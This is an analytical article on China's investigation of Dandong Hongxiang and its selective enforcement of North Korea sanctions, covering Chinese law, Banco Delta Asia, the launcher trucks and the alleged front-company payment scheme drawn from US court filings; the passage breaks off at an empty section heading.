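# China's investigation of Dandong Hongxiang and its selective enforcement against North Korean networks

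## North Korea's trade through China and the laws that govern it

Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd. (Dandong Hongxiang) was a private trading company in Dandong, a city on the North Korean border in China's Liaoning province. Its main owner was the businesswoman Ma Xiaohong. In September 2016 Liaoning police announced an investigation of the company, and on 26 September US prosecutors unsealed charges against it, Ma and three of her executives. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* (2016) that from August 2009 to September 2015 they had used front companies to make dollar payments for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation (Kwangson Bank), a North Korean bank under US sanctions. People who follow the sanctions remember the case mainly for the Chinese investigation. China usually keeps its dealings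 with the North secret, and The Columbian's *Chinese firm charged with plotting to evade N Korea sanctions*, published that month, called the Chinese announcement "unusually explicit". VOA (2016) reported that the US State Department took it as proof that the US and China could work together.

### Trade through Dandong

Dandong faces the North Korean city of Sinuiju across the Yalu River, and most overland trade between the two countries crosses there. Leng's *China's biggest port trading with North Korea defaults on US$150 million bond* put at least two-thirds of all China–North Korea trade through the city in 2017, while The Irish Times' *Bridges of Dandong show strains in China and North Korea's friendship* gave 80 per cent for its old road-and-rail bridge alone. A second bridge opened in October 2026 after standing idle for 12 years. Satellite images from the following month showed dozens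 of heavy trucks near its Chinese end, according to The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026).

China accounted for about a fifth of North Korea's trade in 2000, roughly as much as Japan or South Korea. *China-DPRK Trade* (Haggard and Zhang, 2024) shows that its share rose as the other two withdrew. Japan did so over North Korea's weapons programmes and its abductions of Japanese citizens, and South Korea after the sinking of one of its warships in 2010 and the closure of a joint industrial park in 2016. By 2025 China's share was 98.2 per cent, according to South Korean trade agency data in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). Chinese customs figures put the trade at US$2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, a small sum for a country of China's size. The trade matters more to Liaoning, which in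 those months supplied 63.3 per cent of North Korea's imports from China and took 58 per cent of its exports to China, according to Voice of America's *북한 대중 교역 ‘수입 3위 하이난·수출 3위 산둥’…가발·시계 임가공 거래 주목* (함, 2026).

According to Wertz (2019), the Chinese companies that moved into this trade around 2010 were mostly small or medium-sized private firms in the border provinces, though provincial and city governments owned some. Their legal and illegal business is hard to separate, partly because the UN bans some goods but not similar ones. For example, it bans lead ore but not tungsten ore, and textiles but not wigs. Sino-NK's *Wigs, Eyelashes, and Ore* (2026) found one Dandong company advertising imports of both lead and tungsten ore from North Korea. It also describes Chinese firms sending raw materials across the river for North Korean workers to process, then selling the product abroad with a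 "made in China" label.

China banned imports of North Korean coal and iron ore in April 2016 but still allowed some imports for civilian use that had no link to the weapons programmes, according to the summary of the notice in Chinascope's *China Imposes Restrictions on Trade with North Korea*. Legal and illegal shipments could contain identical coal and differ only in purpose, so a customs officer could not tell them apart by inspecting the cargo.

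Official statistics on North Korea's trade are incomplete. North Korea publishes almost nothing, so analysts rely on Chinese customs data, which Haggard and Zhang treat as a lower bound. After the North's second nuclear test in 2009, Chinese customs moved several months of bilateral trade into a category for unspecified Asian countries. The gap between reported and actual trade is larger for oil. For 2020, China and Russia together reported to the UN that they had delivered about 207,000 barrels of refined petroleum, against an annual cap of 500,000. One UN member state, probably the United States, counted 121 further shipments in the first nine months of that year, which would have carried between 1.7 and 4.6 million barrels, depending on how full the ships were. Even the low estimate is more than three times the cap, though the count comes from a single government.

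### UN resolutions

Three bodies of rules apply to a Chinese company that trades with North Korea, and their prohibitions differ. The first is UN Security Council resolutions. Resolutions adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state, and China voted for every North Korea sanctions resolution from 2006 to 2017, though it could have vetoed them. Resolution 1718 of October 2006 covered weapons-related goods and luxuries. The sanctions left out most ordinary commerce until 2016, when Resolution 2270 extended them to coal and other minerals. Resolutions in 2017 added textiles, seafood and limits on oil.

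The 1718 Committee, made up of Council members, also keeps a list of people and organisations whose assets every state must freeze. Niu (2024), a Chinese arms-control researcher, notes in *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime* that divisions among the major powers had kept the committee from adding any business to the list since 2018. The UN has no police to enforce the sanctions, and its Panel of Experts could only investigate breaches and publish its findings. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed a renewal.

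The United States put Kwangson Bank on its sanctions list in August 2009, six and a half years before the UN did in March 2016. Earlier UN resolutions restricted financial services only if they were linked to weapons programmes, so in principle they did not restrict payment for ordinary trade. All the conduct that US prosecutors attribute to Dandong Hongxiang falls between the two listings, when dealing with the bank could break US law without involving anyone on a UN list.

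### US sanctions and the dollar

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the US sanctions list. Listing a party blocks its assets within US jurisdiction and bars US persons, including banks, from dealing with it without an OFAC licence. The US Department of Justice's 2016 criminal complaint therefore charges a conspiracy to provide services for Kwangson Bank without a licence, and alleges that the offence took place in Essex County, New Jersey.

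Correspondent banking brings dollar payments between foreign companies into the United States. Suppose a company in Dandong owes a supplier in Singapore $100,000. The company's Chinese bank deducts the sum from the company's dollar account. It then makes the payment from its own dollars, which it holds in an account at a US bank, its correspondent. It sends the US bank an instruction with the names of the payer, the payee and the payee's bank. The US bank debits the Chinese bank's account and credits the Singapore bank's, either on its own books or, if the Singapore bank uses a different US correspondent, through an American clearing system. The Singapore bank then credits the supplier. An American bank has therefore performed a service in the United States, even though the goods and the two companies were never there.

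The US correspondent bank checks the names in the payment instruction against OFAC's sanctions list and must block the payment if one matches. It has little other information, and a newly registered company in the British Virgin Islands does not match any name on the list, whoever controls it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy* describes accounts in the names of such companies at Chinese banks with US correspondents, and payments that passed through a bank processing centre in Newark, New Jersey. Prosecutors accused none of the banks of wrongdoing, but they asked a court to forfeit the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. They could attempt this because US forfeiture law can treat a deposit at a foreign bank as if it were in that bank's correspondent account in the United States.

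Jurisdiction of this kind needs an American link, such as a dollar payment, but secondary sanctions let the United States penalise a foreigner for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal involves no dollars, US persons or US goods. For example, an executive order of September 2017 lets the Treasury restrict or close the US correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction connected with North Korean trade. A bank without such an account struggles to offer its customers dollar payments, so a Chinese bank may drop a North Korean client for fear of US penalties even when no Chinese rule requires it to.

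China considers itself bound by UN sanctions but not by those of other countries. Its government opposes what it calls the "wanton use" of unilateral sanctions, a phrase Niu quotes, and calls American enforcement against Chinese companies over conduct abroad "long-arm jurisdiction". In its reports to the 1718 Committee on the 2017 resolutions, China urged certain states to stop using domestic legislation to sanction other countries' companies and citizens. Niu found no public record that China had ever imposed its own sanctions on North Korea. China has passed laws against foreign sanctions since the case, but it held this position before then. Because of this position, Chinese police cannot treat a place on OFAC's list as grounds for arrest.

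### How a resolution becomes enforceable in China

A UN resolution becomes a ground for arrest in China only after Chinese agencies act on it. First, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with authority from the State Council (China's cabinet), sends a circular containing the resolution's text to every central ministry and to the foreign affairs offices of the provincial governments, with copies to Party, military and legislative bodies. The ministries then write the detailed rules. The Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration publish notices that ban or limit particular goods, and the industry ministry and the atomic energy authority join them in issuing notices on dual-use goods.

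The first step is quick and the lists of dual-use goods are slow, as the dates that Niu collected show.

| Resolution | Adopted | Foreign Ministry circular | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 4 March 2016 | 14 June 2016 |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 1 December 2016 | 25 January 2017 |
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | 8 August 2017 | 5 February 2018 |

Niu attributes the delay to the difficulty of identifying the items and getting several agencies to agree on them. The lists are technical. China's Ministry of Commerce's *关于增列禁止向朝鲜出口的两用物项和技术清单公告* (2016), the June notice, bans the export to North Korea of ring magnets made of certain alloys or ferrite, with an outer diameter no more than 1.6 times the inner one, and of tubes or rods of very strong steel above a given width. It classes both as usable for nuclear weapons or missiles. These limits are specific enough for a factory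 to check its magnets against them. According to a Reuters report in NK Econ Watch's *China claims to ban more dual-use products from DPRK* (2016), China had at times before the notice declined to give a full list of the exports it banned, and UN monitors complained that this made its enforcement hard to judge.

In the Chinese legal system, these notices are administrative documents that bind companies but are not law, so they rely on a statute for their authority. The *商务部 海关总署关于执行联合国安理会2375号决议的公告* (2017), issued jointly by China's Ministry of Commerce and customs, gives carrying out UN Resolution 2375 as its purpose and cites the Foreign Trade Law as its legal basis. It bans North Korean textiles immediately but lets goods under earlier written contracts clear customs until 10 December. It orders officials to treat any that arrive later as prohibited imports.

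Those last words make prosecution possible, because Article 151 of China's Criminal Law punishes the smuggling of goods that the state prohibits from import or export. Article 153 separately punishes people who bring ordinary goods past customs without paying duty. Police can also use the offence of illegal business operations (Article 225), which covers unlicensed dealing in restricted goods, the sale of import and export licences, and unlicensed payment or currency business. Another option is money laundering (Article 191), which covers hiding the proceeds of certain crimes, including smuggling.

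None of these articles mentions North Korea or sanctions. To charge a Dandong exporter, an investigator has to show that the cargo was on a Chinese list on the day it crossed, that the exporter evaded customs duty, or that a payment business lacked its licence. None of the articles makes it an offence merely to serve a North Korean bank. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gave the older rules on dual-use, military and nuclear goods a stronger legal basis and tightened checks on end users, but it covers goods, technology and related services, so it is of little use against hidden payments.

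Enforcement is split between the capital and the provinces. Customs is a central agency with officers at the border and its own anti-smuggling police. Provincial and city public security departments handle most economic crime away from the border, which is why the announcement about Dandong Hongxiang came from Liaoning. The local governments that oversee those departments also want the trade to grow. In November 2026, Dandong's commerce bureau set out plans to speed up customs clearance for small-scale border trade through 2030, according to SBS's *중국 단둥, 5년간 대북 교역 확대 방침…신압록강대교 활용*. That trade is lawful and promoting it is part of the bureau's job, but local police who look for violations will be looking among firms their own city is trying to help.

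Finance is the most obscure part of the system. Niu, who updated his survey in May 2024, found no publicly available official Chinese document on financial sanctions against North Korea. China's reports to the UN attribute the measures to "the competent Chinese authorities" or to the government, and he could only infer that the banking regulator was probably in charge. A company that settles payments for a North Korean bank therefore has no public notice telling it what China forbids, as an exporter of magnets does, and outsiders have no published rule against which to judge what Chinese banks and police do.

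## What Beijing did and did not do before 2016

Without a published rule on finance, the best guide to Chinese policy is how Chinese authorities and banks responded when confronted with a case. One explanation of their record is that China acted when its banks risked losing access to dollars, and otherwise preferred quiet administrative steps. A rival explanation, closer to China's own account, is that it carried out UN resolutions at its own pace.

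### Banco Delta Asia, 2005 to 2007

Banco Delta Asia was a small, family-run bank in Macau, a special administrative region of China with its own banking regulator. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named it a "primary money laundering concern". *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* alleged that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years and had helped their agents make secret cash deposits worth millions of dollars. It also alleged that senior bank officials had agreed to put counterfeit US currency into circulation.

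The Treasury acted under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets it order US banks to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts. It can do this on "reasonable grounds", without a conviction. It proposed such an order in September 2005 and issued it 18 months later.

The American proposal immediately caused a run on Banco Delta Asia, and the Macau government replaced the bank's board with its own appointees. Macau's regulators froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*; American officials later put the amount at about $25 million. On 16 September, the day after the American announcement, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority put a manager in charge of the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary. HKMA (2007) gave the protection of depositors as the reason and did not mention North Korea's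 conduct.

Banco Delta Asia and the US Treasury both later relied on a review of the bank's files that Macau commissioned from the accountants Ernst & Young. In Au (2007), *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd*, the bank's chairman argued that the accountants had found no actual money laundering, and that the bank had sent its large deposits of dollar notes to HSBC in Hong Kong for checking. He also claimed that in 1994, after the bank reported counterfeit notes to the Macau police, he told US agents he would give up North Korean cash business, and that they asked him to continue because he was cooperative. The Treasury concluded from the review that the bank's owners and managers had ignored or even encouraged illicit activity. Au was an interested party. *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* describes a filing in which his bank admitted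 buying 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold in three years and serving Tanchon Commercial Bank, which Washington had already blacklisted for its part in arms sales. It is not known what the United States showed Beijing in private, as opposed to Macau.

Arms Control Association's *North Korea Talks Stalled by Banking Dispute* reports that other financial institutions then cut back their dealings with Pyongyang. Au estimated that North Korean business brought in only about 7 per cent of his bank's revenue, too little to justify risking correspondent accounts. In December 2005 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, warned American banks that North Korean agencies and front companies might be looking for other places to put their money.

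Macau's government had reason enough to step in without a decision by Beijing, because it faced a run on a bank with more than 40,000 retail accounts in a territory of about half a million people. The freeze should therefore not be read as Beijing's decision, and the return of the money in 2007 is better evidence of the mainland's approach.

North Korea had withdrawn from the Six-Party Talks, the nuclear negotiations that China hosted, and refused to discuss anything of substance until it got its funds back. On 14 March 2007 the US Treasury announced its final order against the Macau bank, which took effect on 18 April (FinCEN, 2007). The Treasury acknowledged Macau's new anti-money-laundering law and first financial intelligence unit, and applied the order only to the bank. On 19 March the Treasury official Daniel Glaser announced in Beijing that the United States and North Korea had agreed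 on what to do with the frozen money. The US Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds* says it would go to an account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank at Bank of China in Beijing. North Korea pledged to spend the money on humanitarian purposes and education, as Qin (2007) reported in *DPRK funds set to be returned*.

Bank of China refused to take the North Korean money frozen at Banco Delta Asia. In AFP's *Envoys Seek New Bank To Settle North Korea Cash Dispute* (2007), South Korea's chief nuclear negotiator said the bank feared for its credit rating. An unnamed official quoted in North Korean Economy Watch's *Banks balk at handling North's 'dirty' money* (2007) pointed to its Hong Kong listing and foreign shareholders, and said it did not want to handle money that Washington had branded illicit. Glaser returned to Beijing and met officials of the Foreign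 Ministry, the central bank and the banking regulator, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *Bank Buyer Threatens N. Korea Cash Move*. By 10 April Macau was ready to unblock all the accounts, which the United States supported in its *Statement on North Korean-Related Funds Frozen at Banco Delta Asia* (2007), but there was still no bank to receive the money. In June it moved through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a North Korean account at a commercial bank in Russia's Far East.

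This episode supports the dollar explanation better than the freeze does. The American government wanted the transfer, and the Chinese government had reason to want it too, because the dispute was holding up talks in Beijing. Yet Bank of China, which was majority-owned by the Chinese government, refused to accept the money. *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds & US Undermining*, a critique of the American action, argues that any bank that accepted the funds risked Washington's anger, even if American diplomats said they wanted the matter settled. It is not publicly known whether Beijing tried to overrule the bank. The United States did not lift its order against Banco Delta Asia until August 2020, after a legal settlement, according to NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*.

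### The missile-launcher vehicles

On 15 April 2012 North Korea paraded new long-range missiles through Pyongyang on six eight-axle transporter-erector-launchers, vehicles that carry a missile, raise it upright and serve as its launch platform. UN sanctions ban supplying North Korea with vehicles "designed or modified" for this use. The six vehicles looked identical to a model from Wanshan, a Chinese maker of heavy special-purpose trucks, but the Panel of Experts' report that year did not mention China's part in exporting them. 38 North's *Assessing the DPRK Panel of Experts* (2012) criticized the omission.

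The White House said on 23 April 2012 that it had raised the allegations with Beijing. China gave its answer to the Security Council's sanctions committee in October, six months after the parade. According to the UN Panel of Experts (2013), China confirmed that Wanshan had exported six vehicles to North Korea in 2011. It called them lumber transporters, said they could not carry or launch missiles, and concluded that nobody had broken UN sanctions or Chinese law. It later gave the panel a copy of the end-user certificate, dated 5 November 2010. The buyer, a trading company of North Korea's forestry ministry, had certified that the six WS51200 off-road trucks were for transporting timber.

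Other evidence casts doubt on the timber story. Wanshan belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state defence group. On 19 October 2010 the group announced its first export of WS51200 vehicles to a non-governmental foreign customer, a 30 million yuan sale that its staff had been negotiating since 2008. It presented the vehicle as military technology adapted for civilian use, though two members of the panel took this to refer to the manufacturing process rather than the truck's features. If this was the North Korean order, as the dates suggest, each truck cost about 5 million yuan (roughly US$750,000 at the time), a high price for a vehicle meant to haul logs. Image analysts at a UN research institute compared the parade footage with Wanshan's advertising and found that the cabs, fenders, exhausts, fuel tanks and tyres matched exactly.

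The panel thought it "most likely" that North Korea had deliberately broken its guarantee and converted the trucks into launchers. It noted that no resolution prohibited the sale of lumber transporters, but said that the details of the deal remained unclear and that it would keep investigating. The United States did not press the matter. State Department officials told the panel in February 2013 that they understood China had exported only trucks.

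No one at Wanshan or at the affiliate that handled the export is publicly known to have been punished, and China's finding that nobody had broken the law left no ground for punishment. China did not address in that finding whether a defence manufacturer should have doubted a forestry company that wanted its largest off-road chassis. The Security Council partly closed this gap in March 2013 with Resolution 2094, which calls on states to refuse any export they determine could help the North's weapons programmes, even when the buyer gives official assurances.

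China handled a second case in the same report similarly. In May 2012 South Korea seized about 10 tonnes of graphite cylinders from a Chinese-operated container ship travelling from Tianjin to Syria. The shipping papers listed them as lead pipes, but laboratory tests identified a fine-grained graphite usable in rocket nozzles. South Korea said the real sender was a branch of a North Korean company on the UN list. China replied that a Syrian company had bought the goods through a middleman in China, that the Chinese company had not known what the cargo was, and that it would penalise any Chinese entity it found in breach. The panel still wanted to know what role a freight agency in Dalian had played.

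### The bank closure of 2013

North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013, brought a faster response. The Security Council adopted Resolution 2094 on 7 March. A few days later the United States sanctioned the Foreign Trade Bank, North Korea's main foreign exchange bank, which was to have received the Macau money in 2007. US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew raised the matter with Chinese officials in Beijing that month. By the end of April, Bank of China had closed the Foreign Trade Bank's account.

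It announced this on 7 May in a single sentence and gave no reason. A Reuters report carried by VOA described the closure as the first significant step against North Korean business that any Chinese entity had publicly announced since the test. A US Treasury official welcomed the closure and said the Foreign Trade Bank had handled millions of dollars in transactions that benefited North Korea's arms dealer. The outline of the American case against the bank was therefore known, but any evidence Lew took to Beijing was not.

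Chinese experts disagreed about the motive. Zhang Liangui of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, thought Bank of China was probably protecting its reputation, though he also saw political considerations. Ruan Zongze, a former diplomat at a research institute in Beijing, told the New York Times that China was responding to the UN resolution, not to American pressure. That is the official line, but the resolution did not name the Foreign Trade Bank. It did tighten controls on money that might reach the weapons programmes, so China could have applied it to the bank if it accepted the American allegation about arms sales.

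The government may have done more than Bank of China's statement suggests. North Korean Economy Watch's *Chinese Banks cut ties with DPRK Foreign Trade Bank* (2013) collects the press coverage, including an Asahi Shimbun report that China's four largest state-owned commercial banks had suspended transfers to North Korea on the direct instruction of a government agency. A source close to Bank of China said the agency was the one in charge of foreign currency trade. A trading company in Dandong found it could no longer send money across the border. These sources were anonymous and no instruction has been published, but the account matches a report in March by South Korea's Yonhap news agency that Beijing had warned North Korean banks in China to stay within their permitted business or face penalties.

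Money continued to move by other routes. A smaller bank in north-eastern China told the Financial Times that it was still handling large cross-border transfers. A diplomat in Beijing said much of the trade already ran on cash or barter, and an official at a Chinese trading company said couriers could carry money into the North. More than a dozen trading firms told Reuters that goods were moving much as before, despite stricter checks on shipments. Foreign aid agencies, which had used the Foreign Trade Bank openly, had more trouble. The German charity Welthungerhilfe routed 500,000 euros through Chinese accounts, or North Korean accounts in China, to pay for supplies, and its staff carried cash into North Korea.

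### The export list of September 2013

On 23 September 2013, four Chinese agencies published a 236-page list of dual-use goods and technologies banned from export to North Korea. Space Daily's *China bans weaponry related exports to North Korea* reports that the announcement cited the Foreign Trade Law and the UN resolutions as its grounds. The next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the list reflected China's "strict attitude" to enforcing sanctions, but that punishment was not the purpose of the sanctions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Beijing stiffens export bans*.

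Cavazos, Hayes and von Hippel (2013) calculated in *Technical Bulletin #59 on Prohibition of Dual Use Exports to North Korea* that nuclear items took up about 56 per cent of the list's pages and missile items about 32 per cent. The list's compilers had not simply copied the international control lists. They seemed to have chosen items with North Korea's actual programmes in mind, and goods that Chinese companies made and might sell. Cavazos, Hayes and von Hippel inferred from the number of agencies involved that the decision came from the Politburo or higher. They could not tell what prompted it, but suggested that export control officials might have wanted clearer rules, the leadership might have had strategic reasons, or China might have wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the launcher vehicles. They expected enforcement to be harder among private companies than among state-owned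 ones.

### Dollar access or UN resolutions

Fear of losing access to dollars explains two events that the UN explanation cannot: those of 2005, a year before the first UN sanctions on North Korea, and Bank of China's refusal in 2007 of money that the American and North Korean governments had agreed to send it. It also makes sense of the small north-eastern bank's conduct in 2013. An order based on a UN resolution should have bound every Chinese bank, whereas a threat to correspondent accounts matters most to banks with a large international business, and those were the banks that stopped. However, the evidence for this contrast is what one unnamed bank told a newspaper, and Beijing may have left a channel open on purpose.

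The export list fits the UN explanation much better, because no bank's dollar access depended on it and its 236 pages were public. It came six and a half months after Resolution 2094, and the list for Resolution 2371 later took a similar six months. Reluctance over a technical list could not explain every such delay. Macau's official gazette published the text of Resolution 2094, on the central government's order, only on 24 May 2013, eleven weeks after its adoption (Boletim Oficial's *第21/2013號行政長官公告* (2013)).

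China's record of answering the Panel of Experts also counts partly in its favour. The panel's reports for 2014 to 2016 list the requests it sent to governments. According to Niu, China answered 15 of 19, while UN members as a whole answered about a third. But an answer could be as unhelpful as the one about the graphite, and China did not answer at least one earlier request, about a planeload of North Korean arms that Thailand seized in 2009. Niu also cites accounts that China held up the panel's reports in 2010 and 2011 and pressed it to remove embarrassing findings.

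The closure of the Foreign Trade Bank's account is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the UN resolution, the American sanctions and Lew's visit all fell in the same month. Chinese leaders were also angry with Pyongyang. An American listing was not enough by itself to produce a public break, since no Chinese bank made a comparable announcement after the United States listed Kwangson Bank in 2009. Chinese banks may have dropped Kwangson quietly, or a listing may have had an effect only when combined with a nuclear test and a visit from the Treasury Secretary.

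The claim about dollars therefore fits China's large banks better than its government. When a US measure threatened the banks, they acted within weeks, and in 2007 one did so against the apparent interest of its main owner. The government's documented measures were notices and replies to the UN, which took months. The case of the launcher vehicles does not test the claim, because the United States accepted that they were trucks and threatened no bank over them.

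None of these episodes led to a reported criminal case on the mainland. The UN report that covers the launcher vehicles describes such cases in Taiwan, where courts sentenced exporters in 2007, 2008 and 2012 for illegally supplying North Korea with machine tools and industrial computers. The panel confirmed the details of those cases from judgments it found online, while for the trucks and the graphite it had China's summaries of China's own investigations.

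## How Dandong Hongxiang paid and bought for North Korea, 2009 to 2015

US investigators obtained emails, contracts and bank records from Dandong Hongxiang's business, so outsiders can follow its payments more closely than those in the earlier cases. The details come from two US court documents. Prosecutors filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2016) to seize money in Chinese bank accounts, and an FBI agent swore to its contents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd* (2019) is the indictment that a grand jury returned in July 2019. Both documents give only the prosecutors' side. No US court had tried the allegations when the indictment was returned, and the department noted in announcing it that the defendants are presumed innocent.

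### Ma Xiaohong and her companies

Ma Xiaohong began trading across the border in about 1996 and set up her own company in the early 2000s. By 2016 she owned 80 per cent of it. Her three indicted executives were general manager Zhou Jianshu, deputy general manager Hong Jinhua and financial manager Luo Chuanxu. Prosecutors allege that Zhou negotiated the contracts and acquired most of the front companies, that Hong dealt with Kwangson Bank's representatives and received its statements, and that Luo helped to pay suppliers. All three also served as directors of front companies.

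Dandong Hongxiang was the largest company in Ma's Liaoning Hongxiang Group. The group's website listed five others: a freight forwarder, a travel agency, a trade consultancy, and a hotel and a restaurant that were joint ventures with North Korean partners. C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses public data on conflict and security, investigated the group with the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. They published *In China's Shadow* in August 2016, a month before the Chinese police announcement. According to the report, two of the group's companies had offices in the same complex as North Korea's consulate in Dandong. Ma, Zhou and others connected with the group owned or managed ten ships, most of which sailed regularly between China and North Korea.

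A slide presentation that an employee emailed to Ma and Zhou put Dandong Hongxiang's trade at $250 million in 2010, or "more than 20%" of all trade between China and North Korea. This was the company's own claim, and the percentage looks too high, because it implies total trade of under $1.25 billion, far below what Chinese customs recorded for that year. C4ADS used customs records from the data company Panjiva and found $532 million of trade between Dandong Hongxiang and North Korea from January 2011 to September 2015, with about $361 million in imports and $171 million in exports. The average is about $112 million a year, less than half the figure claimed for 2010, though the presentation may have counted other companies in the group.

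Much of this trade was in goods that the UN did not yet restrict, including most of the $232 million of North Korean minerals and other natural resources that the company imported from 2011 to 2013.

The company was open in China about its North Korean connections. Its presentation named four kinds of customer: companies affiliated with the North Korean government, North Korean buyers living in China, small traders without an import or export licence, and aid projects for North Korea for which China's "Commerce Department" invited bids. In July 2010 the city of Dandong drew attention to press reports of a pilot scheme in which Dandong Hongxiang and Kwangson Bank would settle trade in Chinese currency. Only the United States had listed Kwangson by then, so the arrangement broke no UN listing. US prosecutors allege that the company concealed its North Korean connections from American banks.

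### From Kwangson Bank to the supplier

After OFAC listed Kwangson on 11 August 2009, the bank could no longer send dollars through American banks under its own name. North Korean companies still wanted goods from foreign suppliers, and some suppliers insisted on dollars, so a scheme for settling trade in Chinese currency could cover only some of the purchases.

Prosecutors allege that Dandong Hongxiang filled the gap by acting as a "third-party payer", a company that pays a bill on someone else's behalf. They describe several variants, but a typical purchase went as follows:

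1. A North Korean trading company ordered goods and deposited the price with Kwangson, or Kwangson guaranteed that it would pay.
2. Kwangson paid Dandong Hongxiang, either from its office in Dandong or through a dollar account that the company held at a Kwangson branch in Pyongyang.
3. Dandong Hongxiang sent dollars from its own account at a Chinese bank to the account of one of its front companies.
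4. The front company paid the foreign supplier in dollars through a US correspondent bank.

Kwangson and Dandong Hongxiang could settle with each other without using an American bank. Kwangson's statements for the Pyongyang account cover two periods in 2015, about 11 weeks in total. In those weeks Dandong Hongxiang received $11.1 million through the account, including $8.3 million in cash withdrawals. Many deposits carried a note naming a trading company or a product, such as urea (a nitrogen fertiliser), coal or pesticide, and Dandong Hongxiang often withdrew the same amount at about the same time. Prosecutors infer that the account served as a ledger of what Kwangson owed Dandong Hongxiang for purchases.

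It is less clear where Dandong Hongxiang got all the dollars it spent from its accounts in China. Prosecutors suggested that North Korean coal sales supplied some of them. Four of the front companies received $4.4 million from a Chinese coal broker between July 2012 and February 2015. A spreadsheet in Dandong Hongxiang's possession showed the broker buying coal from North Korean agencies, including one on the US sanctions list. But prosecutors alleged only "upon information and belief" that coal money financed the illegal purchases.

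According to the indictment, there were at least 22 front companies. The U.S. Department of Justice had named 22 in its forfeiture complaint: 13 in Hong Kong, four in the British Virgin Islands, two in the Seychelles and one each in Anguilla, England and Wales. Zhou paid a Panama-based law firm 7,500 yuan (about $1,100) for each company it supplied in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. Some were "shelf companies", which an agent registers in advance and then sells. Eleven of the 13 Hong Kong companies listed the same room in a 24-storey office building as their address, and investigators who went there found a different firm's nameplate on the wall.

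The emails also show that in June 2011 someone at the law firm warned Zhou that, because of sanctions, banks would not open accounts for companies with North Korean shareholders or chief executives. Two days later he asked for six companies. The exchange shows that he had heard about the sanctions, but it is weak evidence of guilt because his company had Chinese owners. His 2013 statement to a Swiss company, that neither Dandong Hongxiang nor one of its front companies had any link to a sanctioned North Korean party, is more damaging. Kwangson had guaranteed the contract they were discussing, and at around the same time Zhou sent the Swiss company a document reporting that Kwangson was on the US list.

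Prosecutors tried to seize 25 accounts at 12 Chinese banks, including several of China's largest and the small Bank of Dandong, in which Dandong Hongxiang owned shares. Twenty of the accounts were in Dandong Hongxiang's own name. The other five belonged to front companies and were at China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. Prosecutors allege that the front companies held accounts at 12 Chinese banks with US correspondents, but the accounts they tried to seize show front companies at only these two. Other front companies may have had accounts elsewhere.

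Dandong Hongxiang was not on the US sanctions list in these years, and some of its transfers passed through American banks under its own name. The front companies gave it extra protection because Dandong Hongxiang advertised its North Korean business, whereas a compliance officer who looked up a new British Virgin Islands company would have found almost nothing. Prosecutors saw no legitimate reason for the trouble and expense of such a network.

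The company's dollar business grew greatly after the bank's listing. According to the indictment, its transactions through US correspondent banks rose from about $1.3 million in the roughly three years before August 2009 to about $110 million from 2011 to 2014. The forfeiture complaint gives the same two amounts but applies the second to transactions at Standard Chartered alone from 2009 to 2015.

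The $110 million also does not measure Kwangson's use of the American financial system, because it includes any dollar business Dandong Hongxiang did. Some of that business had nothing to do with North Korea. C4ADS found at least 164 shipments, mostly of glass products, from Dandong Hongxiang to American companies. The purchases in which prosecutors describe a specific role for Kwangson total much less.

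### A fertiliser order in 2013

In one of those purchases, Zhou emailed a North Korean trading company on 6 March 2013, offering 20,000 tonnes of urea at $480 a tonne. Dandong Hongxiang would not load the cargo until Kwangson confirmed that the buyer had deposited the money. Zhou sent the final contract on 22 March, promising delivery within 30 days of the deposit. Meanwhile, one of the Hong Kong front companies arranged to buy 10,000 tonnes from a distributor in Singapore.

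Between 6 May and 21 June, Dandong Hongxiang deposited $4,835,530 in Fully Max Trading's account at China Merchants Bank. Fully Max was a front company in the British Virgin Islands, and prosecutors believe its director was a relative of Ma's who worked for Dandong Hongxiang. The two related companies both had accounts in China, but the money passed through a US correspondent account at Standard Chartered and the bank's processing centre in Newark, so North Korea's fertiliser order came before a grand jury there.

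Fully Max paid the Singapore distributor in seven instalments between 8 May and 18 June, and these payments also passed through the US financial system. The American banks could not tell from the transfers that a North Korean company had ordered the urea or that Kwangson held its deposit.

The two court documents differ on how much the distributor received. The indictment treats the entire $4,835,530 as a payment to the distributor, but the earlier complaint, which itemises the transfers more fully, traces only $3,889,388 to it. Neither accounts for the remaining $946,142. At Zhou's price, 10,000 tonnes of urea would have cost the North Korean buyer $4.8 million, close to the amount deposited. The $3,889,388 may therefore be what the supplier charged and the rest Dandong Hongxiang's margin, but this is a guess based on the arithmetic.

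The order is especially important to the case because the one charge for actually violating the sanctions covers only March to June 2013, the months of this transaction. The other two charges are for conspiracy.

### Sugar, fertiliser and the price of secrecy

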